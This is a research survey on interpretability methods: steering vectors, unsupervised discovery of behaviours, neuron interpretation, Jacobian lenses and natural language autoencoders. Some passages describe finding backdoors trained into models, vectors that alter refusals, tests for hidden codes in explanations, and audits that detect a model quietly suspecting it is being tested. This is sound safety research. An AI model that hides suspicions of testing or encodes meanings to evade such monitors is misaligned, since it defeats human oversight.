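*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) shows how to find a direction for a behaviour in a new model without contrasting examples for that model. The method extracts a direction for the behaviour from each of several source models, converts these directions to a shared coordinate system and averages them. It then reconstructs the direction in the new model from that model's activations on a set of anchor inputs. People still have to choose the behaviour and label examples of it for the source models.

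### How many pairs a vector needs

Braun measured how quickly the average converges as more pairs are added. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates the scores. Even if the differences were pure noise, a vector from 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.55 (the square root of 150/500) with the reference. A score of 0.95 is far enough above that to be informative.

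The number required depends on how well the pairs agree. Suppose each pair's difference is a true direction plus independent noise, and c is its typical cosine with the true direction. Averaging n pairs divides the squared length of the noise by n, so the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction is about

1 / √(1 + (1/c² − 1)/n)

A researcher needs 28 pairs to reach 0.95 when c = 0.5, and 222 when c = 0.2. Braun's curves are consistent with this, since they settled fastest for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, whose pairs agreed most.

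But a stable vector can still steer poorly. Braun tried seven ways of writing the prompts, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. When the prompts had an instruction and no pre-written answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets. Yet these vectors steered no better than those from pre-written answers. They were probably stable because the same instructions recur across the pairs, so the difference within each pair includes whatever the instructions contribute, whether or not it is relevant to the behaviour.

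### Inputs that move the wrong way

Both studies score steering on multiple-choice questions by taking the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracting the logit of the other answer. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate token before converting the scores into probabilities. If steering raises this difference from 0.5 to 2, the effect on that question is 1.5. If the difference instead falls to 0.2, the effect is −0.3, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was meant to promote.

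Tan and colleagues ran this test on 40 datasets and looked at individual questions, whereas earlier papers had mostly reported averages. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Braun found the same on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. A positive average can hide this, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

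The failures depended partly on the format of the answers. A vector often worked better when the desired answer was option A than when it was option B, or the reverse, and on yes-or-no questions its effect depended on which word was the desired answer. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the data they used to extract the vectors, so that data did not cause the imbalance. The imbalance also differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which would shift the score before steering but not the change that steering makes. These two format effects explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of the variation in others remained unexplained.

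Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that the model may represent what people regard as one behaviour as several. The last explanation may apply to the short-sightedness dataset, where the effects fall into two separate clusters. Steerability also varied more with the behaviour than with the model. Datasets ranked similarly in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

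### Which vectors are likely to fail

Braun found two warning signs that a researcher can check before steering anything, using only the activations that went into the vector.

A steering vector can be less reliable when the differences from separate pairs point in different directions. In the two-dimensional example, the three differences were (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 1), and each has a cosine of at least 0.98 with the steering vector. Suppose they had been (4, 1), (−1, 3) and (0, −1). Their average would be (1, 1), with cosines of 0.86, 0.45 and −0.71, so adding it would push the third case against its own difference. Across the 36 behaviours, those with a higher average cosine tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

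Disagreement among the differences also shortens the vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. In the first example, the differences have an average length of 3.2, the same as the vector's. In the second, their average length is 2.8, but the vector's is only 1.4. In Braun's data too, the harder a behaviour was to steer, the longer the individual differences tended to be relative to the averaged vector.

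The other warning sign is that the two groups of activations overlap when projected onto the line through their averages. Braun measured the separation by d′, the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of each group. With the averages at −1 and 1 and a spread of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a spread of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. A low d′ predicted weak and unreliable steering.

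Braun also used two standard classifiers to look for other directions that might separate the groups better. Even for a behaviour that was hard to steer, the positive and negative activations no longer overlapped along the classifiers' directions. This is only weak evidence that the activations contain information the difference of averages misses, because Braun fitted and checked the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. These have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labelled. The more reliable finding is that behaviours with poorer separation along the classifiers' directions were also harder to steer.

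Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The comparison of prompt styles supports this. Vectors for the same behaviour extracted with different prompt styles were often nearly perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well on average and mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Better prompts did not make steering reliable for the difficult behaviours. However, the evidence is correlational and comes from one model's multiple-choice answers.

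The effects of vectors from different styles agreed much less on individual questions than across whole datasets, and some were negatively correlated. This is a reason not to call any one of these vectors "the" direction for a behaviour.

### Moving a vector to a new prompt

In practice, people will apply a steering vector to prompts unlike those used to extract it. Tan and colleagues simulated this in 2024 by extracting a vector under one set of instructions and applying it under another. The instructions encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour and were added either to the user's message or to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

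Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well under the new one. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effect was weaker on average, and for several behaviours a reasonable change of prompt made the vector fail.

Steering vectors transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The relationship was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the gap in behaviour and the success of the transfer. It is still inconvenient, because people want steering most when a model does not already behave as they wish, and that is also when a vector extracted under a different prompt is less likely to work.

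### Searching for directions with large effects

All of these methods require someone to choose a behaviour first. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) search for vectors without specifying a behaviour. They assume that a direction matters to a network if a small push along it in an early layer causes an unusually large change in a later one.

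The search needs a model, a choice of two layers and as little as one prompt. It starts from a random vector v, adds v to the residual stream at the early layer, and measures how far the activations at the later layer move. Gradient ascent then adjusts v to increase that movement while keeping its length fixed at R. In its simplest form the problem is to maximise

‖a₁(v) − a₁(0)‖² + ‖a₂(v) − a₂(0)‖² + ... subject to ‖v‖ = R

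where aₜ(v) is the later layer's activation at token t when v is present. Without the limit on length, the search could increase the change simply by making v longer.

Different starting points can lead to different vectors. To avoid finding the same vector repeatedly, Mack and Turner can force each new one to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. This doesn't guarantee a new behaviour, because later layers may map two perpendicular vectors to the same output, as a commenter on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* points out.

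The vector changes nothing if its length, R, is too small, and makes the model produce gibberish if R is too large. For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a value in between that gave varied and fluent text. Random vectors of the same length mostly led the model to reword its usual answer, if they changed it at all. This would be expected if only a few directions matter, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to each of them. Another commenter, working with a model of about a billion parameters, got decent results by choosing the R that produced the most diverse outputs.

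The method produces vectors without labels, so a person generates text with each one and decides what it does. Mack and Turner used a single arithmetic problem to find a vector that made a small Qwen model reason step by step, which raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11 to 63 percent. They also trained 32 perpendicular vectors on one prompt that a larger Qwen model refused to answer. Most of these vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, and they singled out four as interesting. Two of the four made the model interpret ambiguous questions, such as how to mine for diamonds, as questions about a fantasy game.

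They also tested whether the search could expose a backdoor, a hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model. It found backdoors in an arithmetic task from one ordinary prompt that didn't trigger them, but failed on subtler ones. The search therefore can't rule out hidden behaviours when it finds none.

Another objection in the comments is that the vectors can produce activations that no real text would. They would then show what a network can be made to do, which may differ from what it normally does. One reason for optimism is that the search found known backdoors without optimising for any particular behaviour.

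Strong steering along a named direction can also change a model's behaviour without showing that the model normally relies on that direction. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tested an SAE latent that earlier work had linked to whether a model recognises a person or thing, and had used for steering. Raising the latent to the value used in the published steering, which was higher than any in its unedited activations, clearly changed the model's behaviour, but raising it to the top of its natural range did not. Finding out whether a model relies on a direction therefore requires a test at natural strengths.

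### From vectors to adapters

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the text. Mack and Turner also tried more flexible low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's weight matrices. They applied the adapters to the output weights of an MLP, so the change in activations depended on which neurons were active. The search was otherwise the same. One adapter, again found using a single arithmetic prompt, made a small model work through mathematics in Portuguese.

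Adapters can express more than a vector can, but they are harder to interpret as a single feature. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied published cases where fine-tuning with low-rank adapters led a model to generalise in surprising ways. In many of these cases, the adapter had in effect learned to add one constant steering vector.

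The forum post *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* extracted vectors without labelled examples by training adapters on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Training rewarded the adapters for changing the model's next-token probabilities, and a second term in the loss favoured confident predictions to keep the text from becoming gibberish. Each run used 384 prompts written to draw the model away from its usual assistant manner. The vector for each layer was the average difference between the adapted and original activations. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then described how the outputs had changed.

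In 5 of 20 runs, the vector closely reproduced what the adapter did. Three of those five vectors, for asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy, could be turned up and down cleanly. Gemini described a fourth as adding a third character to the conversation, but subtracting it produced alliterative, poetic text, so the vector was probably a mixture. One adapter made the model rude almost everywhere, and its vector could not reproduce the effect, so a search limited to vectors would presumably miss that kind of behaviour.

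*Deep causal transcoding*, a successor to Mack and Turner's search, extracts many steering vectors from a single fit. It trains a shallow network, in effect a transcoder, to imitate how ten or more layers of the model respond to changes in their input. The network's input directions serve as the steering vectors, and its output directions indicate what changes downstream.

Another approach is to group a model's internal states first, then steer the model towards one of the groups. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) does this with clusters learned without labels. When asked to sum the numbers from 1 to 11, the unsteered model added them one at a time. Steering it towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval" made it use a different method. Such switches work only when the prompt already allows the alternative.

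### Axes from repeated samples

*Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) finds stylistic directions from the variation among a model's answers to the same prompt. The method samples 30 answers with increased randomness and averages the second-to-last layer's activations over the tokens of each answer, which gives 30 points in activation space. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the points spread out most and the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread. The method keeps these two directions and involves no training.

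Mallavarapu and Gu name each axis by steering the model in both directions along it and showing the resulting texts to a second language model, Llama 3 8B, which supplies a short label such as "formality" or "sarcasm". People were involved only in the evaluation, where eight annotators listed the stylistic controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. On the best of four models, Qwen3.5-4B, 73 percent of the axes matched a control an annotator had requested. On average, the axes covered 44 percent of each annotator's requests, close to the maximum of about 52 percent possible with two axes per prompt.

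Mallavarapu and Gu matched labels leniently, using an embedding-similarity threshold low enough for "cynicism" to count as "sarcasm". A stricter threshold gave lower precision. Two other checks are more reassuring. When they repeated the whole procedure with nine random seeds, 82.5 percent of the labelled axes reappeared. When they ran the same analysis on embeddings of the 30 texts instead of the model's activations, precision fell to 38 percent because the main axes tracked surface properties such as length. The activations evidently contributed something that was harder to find from the texts alone.

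DeepSeek-7B-Chat did much worse, with a precision of 35 percent. The method returns whatever varies most between samples, which in that model was mainly the structure of the answers, not their style.

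## Reading neurons directly and describing activations in words

Researchers can also look for features by studying the network's own neurons, listing the output words that an activation makes more likely, or training a language model to describe the activation in sentences. None of these methods requires training a dictionary or extracting a steering vector.

### What a neuron reads and writes

Many current language models replace the original transformer's ReLU neurons with a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the vector x that enters the MLP:

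a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Training sets the directions g and u. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones towards zero, so g · x acts as a gate on u · x. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the neuron's activation is about 5.7. If g · x is −3 and u · x is still 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is about −0.3. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7. A neuron can therefore be strongly active with either sign. Researchers call the two signs its poles, and each pole can have a different function.

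The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where the vector w is the same for every token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a context-gated steering vector, and it tests neurons for both detection and steering. Researchers can interpret a neuron from the texts that activate it or from the effect of w on the model's output, and the two methods can lead to different interpretations.

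### Old and new evidence on neurons

Early attempts to interpret the neurons of language models had little success. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two from 2023. In a small one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

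In Claude 3 Sonnet, automated descriptions worked better for SAE latents than for neurons. Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the latents duplicated single neurons. They correlated the activations of each latent in a random sample with those of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire came to a much more favourable view of neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many separate MLPs, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and an additional shared expert processes every token.

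Their first test measured how many neurons the model needs at once. On each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons per layer in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's text prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent, so a researcher explaining what the experts did on one token can ignore most of their neurons.

The figure excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) includes it and finds that the same procedure keeps about 18 percent of the model's active neurons. If one ranks all the neurons together, including the shared expert's, the model needs 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss.

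inneratom-ai then ran the test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent. In all four families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times, though over narrower ranges of size. The count matters more than the share to anyone trying to read a computation in full, and by that measure larger models are harder to read even if each of their neurons is clear.

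### Modes and descriptions

Even when a computation needs only a few neurons at once, those neurons may be hard to understand. To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive its activation in a given text and which later neurons use its output. They grouped cases with similar connections and called each group a mode. Each mode is a function of the neuron, and texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons they studied had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

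Language-model agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

This test is easy because it uses random text, which rarely mentions Colorado. A vague description such as "places in the American West" would do almost as well as an exact one. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would make the test harder and show whether the description is too broad or too narrow.

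The judge's accuracy would also mean less in ordinary use, where strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of those passages and 5 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages would be real cases.

Two further tests of the descriptions were stricter. In the first, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that replacing those activations could have undone. In the second, a model wrote new text from the descriptions, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would probably fail both tests, so these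 results are better evidence than the 95 percent figure.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that all such results depend on which texts the researchers used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not stay simple there. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would.

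In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai tested this in two such models by grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The test did not include the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

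### How the two results can both hold

The 82 percent figure shows that most latents are not copies of single neurons, but the neurons could still be interpretable. A latent in the residual stream can draw on many neurons in all the earlier layers. If its strength were the sum of k neurons that vary independently and by equal amounts, its correlation with each of them would be 1/√k, which falls below 0.3 once k reaches 12. A latent that combines a dozen interpretable neurons in this way would therefore have no matching neuron by this measure.

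The description scores are harder to reconcile, since descriptions of neurons scored badly in 2024 and well in 2026. The two studies used different models, and the later one had much better tools, with agents that could run experiments as well as read passages. It also concentrated on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and that descriptions are most precise in those ranges. Weak activations are common and often have no clear theme, so neurons will seem harder to interpret in a study that gives them much weight.

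However, the Goodfire results don't show whether neurons are easier or harder to describe than SAE latents. Latents could still be easier to describe in the newer model, as they were in Claude 3 Sonnet. But the results do weaken the case for treating neurons as hopeless to interpret.

### Whether superposition was the wrong diagnosis

Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers turned away from neurons because they misread the early evidence. He attributes most neurons that seem to detect several different things to what he calls recursive generalization, rather than to superposition. In this process, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process might think the combination was arbitrary.

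The essay's main experiment uses InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which researchers first described these problems. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

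Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If superposition were the cause, the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things.

The essay also disputes the classic examples. One neuron in the original network responded to both cats and cars, which Cammarata now attributes to a V shape that both share. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a structure that fits that explanation.

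For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on how far one goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic appeared to have unrelated jobs until it was found to often detect when the word "boat" is about to come next. That interpretation may well be right, but someone looking for a common theme has a good chance of finding one, so the estimate needs a test by people who don't know which answer to expect. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90 percent claim.

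*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes reactions from three other researchers who were less enthusiastic about the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of the field.

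*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found contrary evidence in AlexNet, another early image network. Compared with the principal components of its activations, AlexNet's neurons gave a less complete account of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. This counts less against Cammarata's essay because the essay agrees that old architectures produced messy neurons and blames the architecture.

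Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition would not disappear. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If the neurons stand for many more than 4,096 distinct concepts, those concepts must overlap in the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs. The essay's argument is mainly relevant to whether the neurons inside the MLP also need untangling.

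### Translating a direction into output words

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes to the model's answer. This required a way to read the vector w, so they used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which an Anthropic team had introduced earlier that year for reading activations in a model's middle layers.

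A Jacobian is a table of slopes. For one token in one text, it records how much each number near the end of the network would change if one number in a middle layer changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over a large number of token positions to get one matrix J for each layer. With U as the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, the lens reads an activation h as

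scores = U J h

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h tends to promote. Replacing h with w gives the words that a neuron promotes. The logit lens, an older tool, applies U directly, so it treats a middle layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last layer.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from the inputs that activate it, but its output has a single function. An automated description based on its activations doesn't mention John.

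Shone and Dunlap used such readings to answer three objections to interpreting neurons directly. The first is that individual neurons respond to unrelated things. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. The second is that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

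The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so someone reading them could still follow how the model recalled it.

The first answer only partly addresses the original objection. A detector for Gospel texts that also responds to password crackers is a bad detector, even if it writes the same name in both cases. The lens may also bias interpretation toward a simple reading, because it shows two ideas that share a word as the same word.

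Averaging creates its own problem because a few token positions have very noisy slopes. If 99 positions have a slope of 1 and one has a slope of −200, the average is about −1, which has the wrong sign for almost every position. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October issue of *Circuits Updates*, reduce this noise with a version called the J++ lens. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. They also compute the slopes differently and filter out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, it more reliably revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which might be "Texas" when the question asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

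Both versions produce only a weighted list of tokens. A name or idea that takes several tokens can appear only as fragments or related words. The list also has no grammar, so "the bank owes the customer" and "the customer owes the bank" could give the same words with the same scores, and a belief such as "the user's first language is probably Russian" might appear only as "Russian". Because J is an average, a direction that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half may appear to do nothing.

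An SAE has a similar limit, with latents in place of tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to explain why they wanted a method that writes sentences.

### Training one model to write and another to rebuild

Several groups had already trained language models to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. Training them requires questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained, so it covers only the kinds of information that researchers can check. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't require such answers. Anthropic reasons that nobody can grade an explanation directly, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Instead, a second model tries to rebuild the activation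 from the explanation, and researchers measure how close it comes.

The first model, the verbalizer, has the same architecture as the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt it to describe an activation, and they replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with that activation. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the studied model up to the layer that the activation came from. It takes the paragraphs as input, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

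Plain copies of the model are a poor starting point for the verbalizer and reconstructor, because a verbalizer that has never had an activation in its prompt writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by cutting off many text snippets at random points and having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one up to the cut. They fine-tune the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations.

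Reinforcement learning then improves both. For an activation h, the verbalizer writes an explanation z, the reconstructor R produces R(z), and the verbalizer receives the reward

r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

In the versions for open models, the verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor takes a supervised learning step on the same batch, with the correct activation as its target. Explained variance reaches 60 to 80 percent.

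### What the reconstruction goal leaves open

A good reconstruction guarantees that the text carries information about the activation in a form this particular reconstructor can use, but not that the text is true. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "France" and "Japan" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions, and therefore the loss and rewards, would be unchanged, even though statements about either country would be wrong.

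Initial training on the summaries teaches both models to use words in their usual sense, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from that starting point. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text, without access to the activations, so the verbalizer first learns to describe what a reader would expect and only later, through the reward, what the activation contains.

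Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, and the gap didn't grow over training. Shortening them to a few sentences or removing contradictions lowered it more, but those changes also remove information. The test can detect a code that depends on exact wording, because translation would destroy it, but it can miss a consistent swap of meanings, as with the two countries, which could survive translation.

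### Informative explanations and false ones

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations become more informative during training. They used five tasks where they could tell in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when it can be inferred from the context. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent, so most of its ability came from the initial summaries. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks are useful for comparing NLAs but not for establishing whether NLAs provide information missing from the text.

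Editing an explanation gives more direct evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". Steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

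A second experiment avoids the objection that a vector built from the word "mouse" will promote that word anywhere. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the explanation to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and the resulting vector produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. The edit changed only the word for the consequence, so the explanation had evidently captured something about how the model understood the situation.

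Yet the explanations contain many false statements, and the rate stays about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA explanation included the name of a particular chronicle that never appeared in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations.

The reward helps to explain why such errors persist. Naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor, because it indicates that the text is about Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction suffered most from the loss of true claims, less from the loss of false claims that fitted the topic, and least from the loss of unrelated ones. These differences hold only on average and are too noisy to show whether a single claim is true. It is more practical to check whether a claim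 recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims are more likely to be true.

Researchers can check statements about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for statements about what the model believes, which interest them most. Anthropic has used NLAs in audits to look for signs that a model suspects a test without saying so. To test these readings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and steered the model, all to vary how likely Claude Opus 4.6 was to suspect a test. The NLA readings moved in the expected direction each time, even in transcripts where the model hardly ever voiced a suspicion. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

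## How concept frequency and dictionary size limit coverage

An SAE has a fixed number of latents to cover everything in its training text, so some concepts get their own latent and others don't. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents for only about 60 percent of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them and name tens of streets in many.

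To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described each latent based on the texts that activated it. A person then judged whether any description identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important part of what the latent represented. A latent described as representing physicists of the mid-20th century would not have counted for Feynman, but it would have barely qualified if the description had added "especially Richard Feynman".

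This procedure can miss a latent that ranks sixth or has a poor description, so 60 percent may be somewhat too low. Even so, the dictionary fails to isolate much of what the model has learned.

### One over the number of living latents

Templeton and colleagues then ran the search on four categories of 100 to 200 concepts each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with single-word names that have few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts are rough, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. Even so, the SAEs almost always had a latent for elements that appeared often in the text, and lacked one for elements that appeared rarely.

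In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency reached a threshold slightly below one over the number of living latents. Dead latents don't count because they never activate and so can't represent anything.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Living latents | One over living latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | once in 1 million tokens |
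| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many living latents, so it reached concepts about four times rarer. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of living latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

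With 12 million living latents, the threshold is about 83 mentions per billion tokens. Covering a concept that appears only once per billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion living latents. If 65 percent of the latents died again, reaching that number would mean training nearly 3 billion.

The count of dead latents is approximate because a sample of 10 million tokens can miss very rare concepts. A latent that is active only for a concept that turns up at random once in 12 million tokens would stay inactive through such a sample about 43 percent of the time, so a few of the "dead" latents may have been working latents for rare concepts. But most of them probably weren't, because Gao and colleagues' later changes to the training kept most latents from dying.

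The SAEs' training text was very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's, so it is unclear whether a rare concept lacks a latent because it was rare in the SAE's data or in the language model's. If the cause is the SAE's data, training the SAE on text that mentions the concept more often would help. The rule is also based on concrete things with one-word names. A word search can't count how often a text involves deception, so the rule gives no direct estimate of the dictionary size needed for a concept like that.

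### Several latents can stand in for a missing one

A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of other latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A thousand latents make almost half a million pairs, so a dictionary can distinguish far more concepts than it has latents.

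A concept without its own latent is harder to detect or change. In this example, the first latent is also active for Los Angeles and the second for Buffalo. A monitor would have to check that both are active at once, and its designer would have to know which two to check. Switching off either latent would also affect other cities.

### Why the loss favours common concepts

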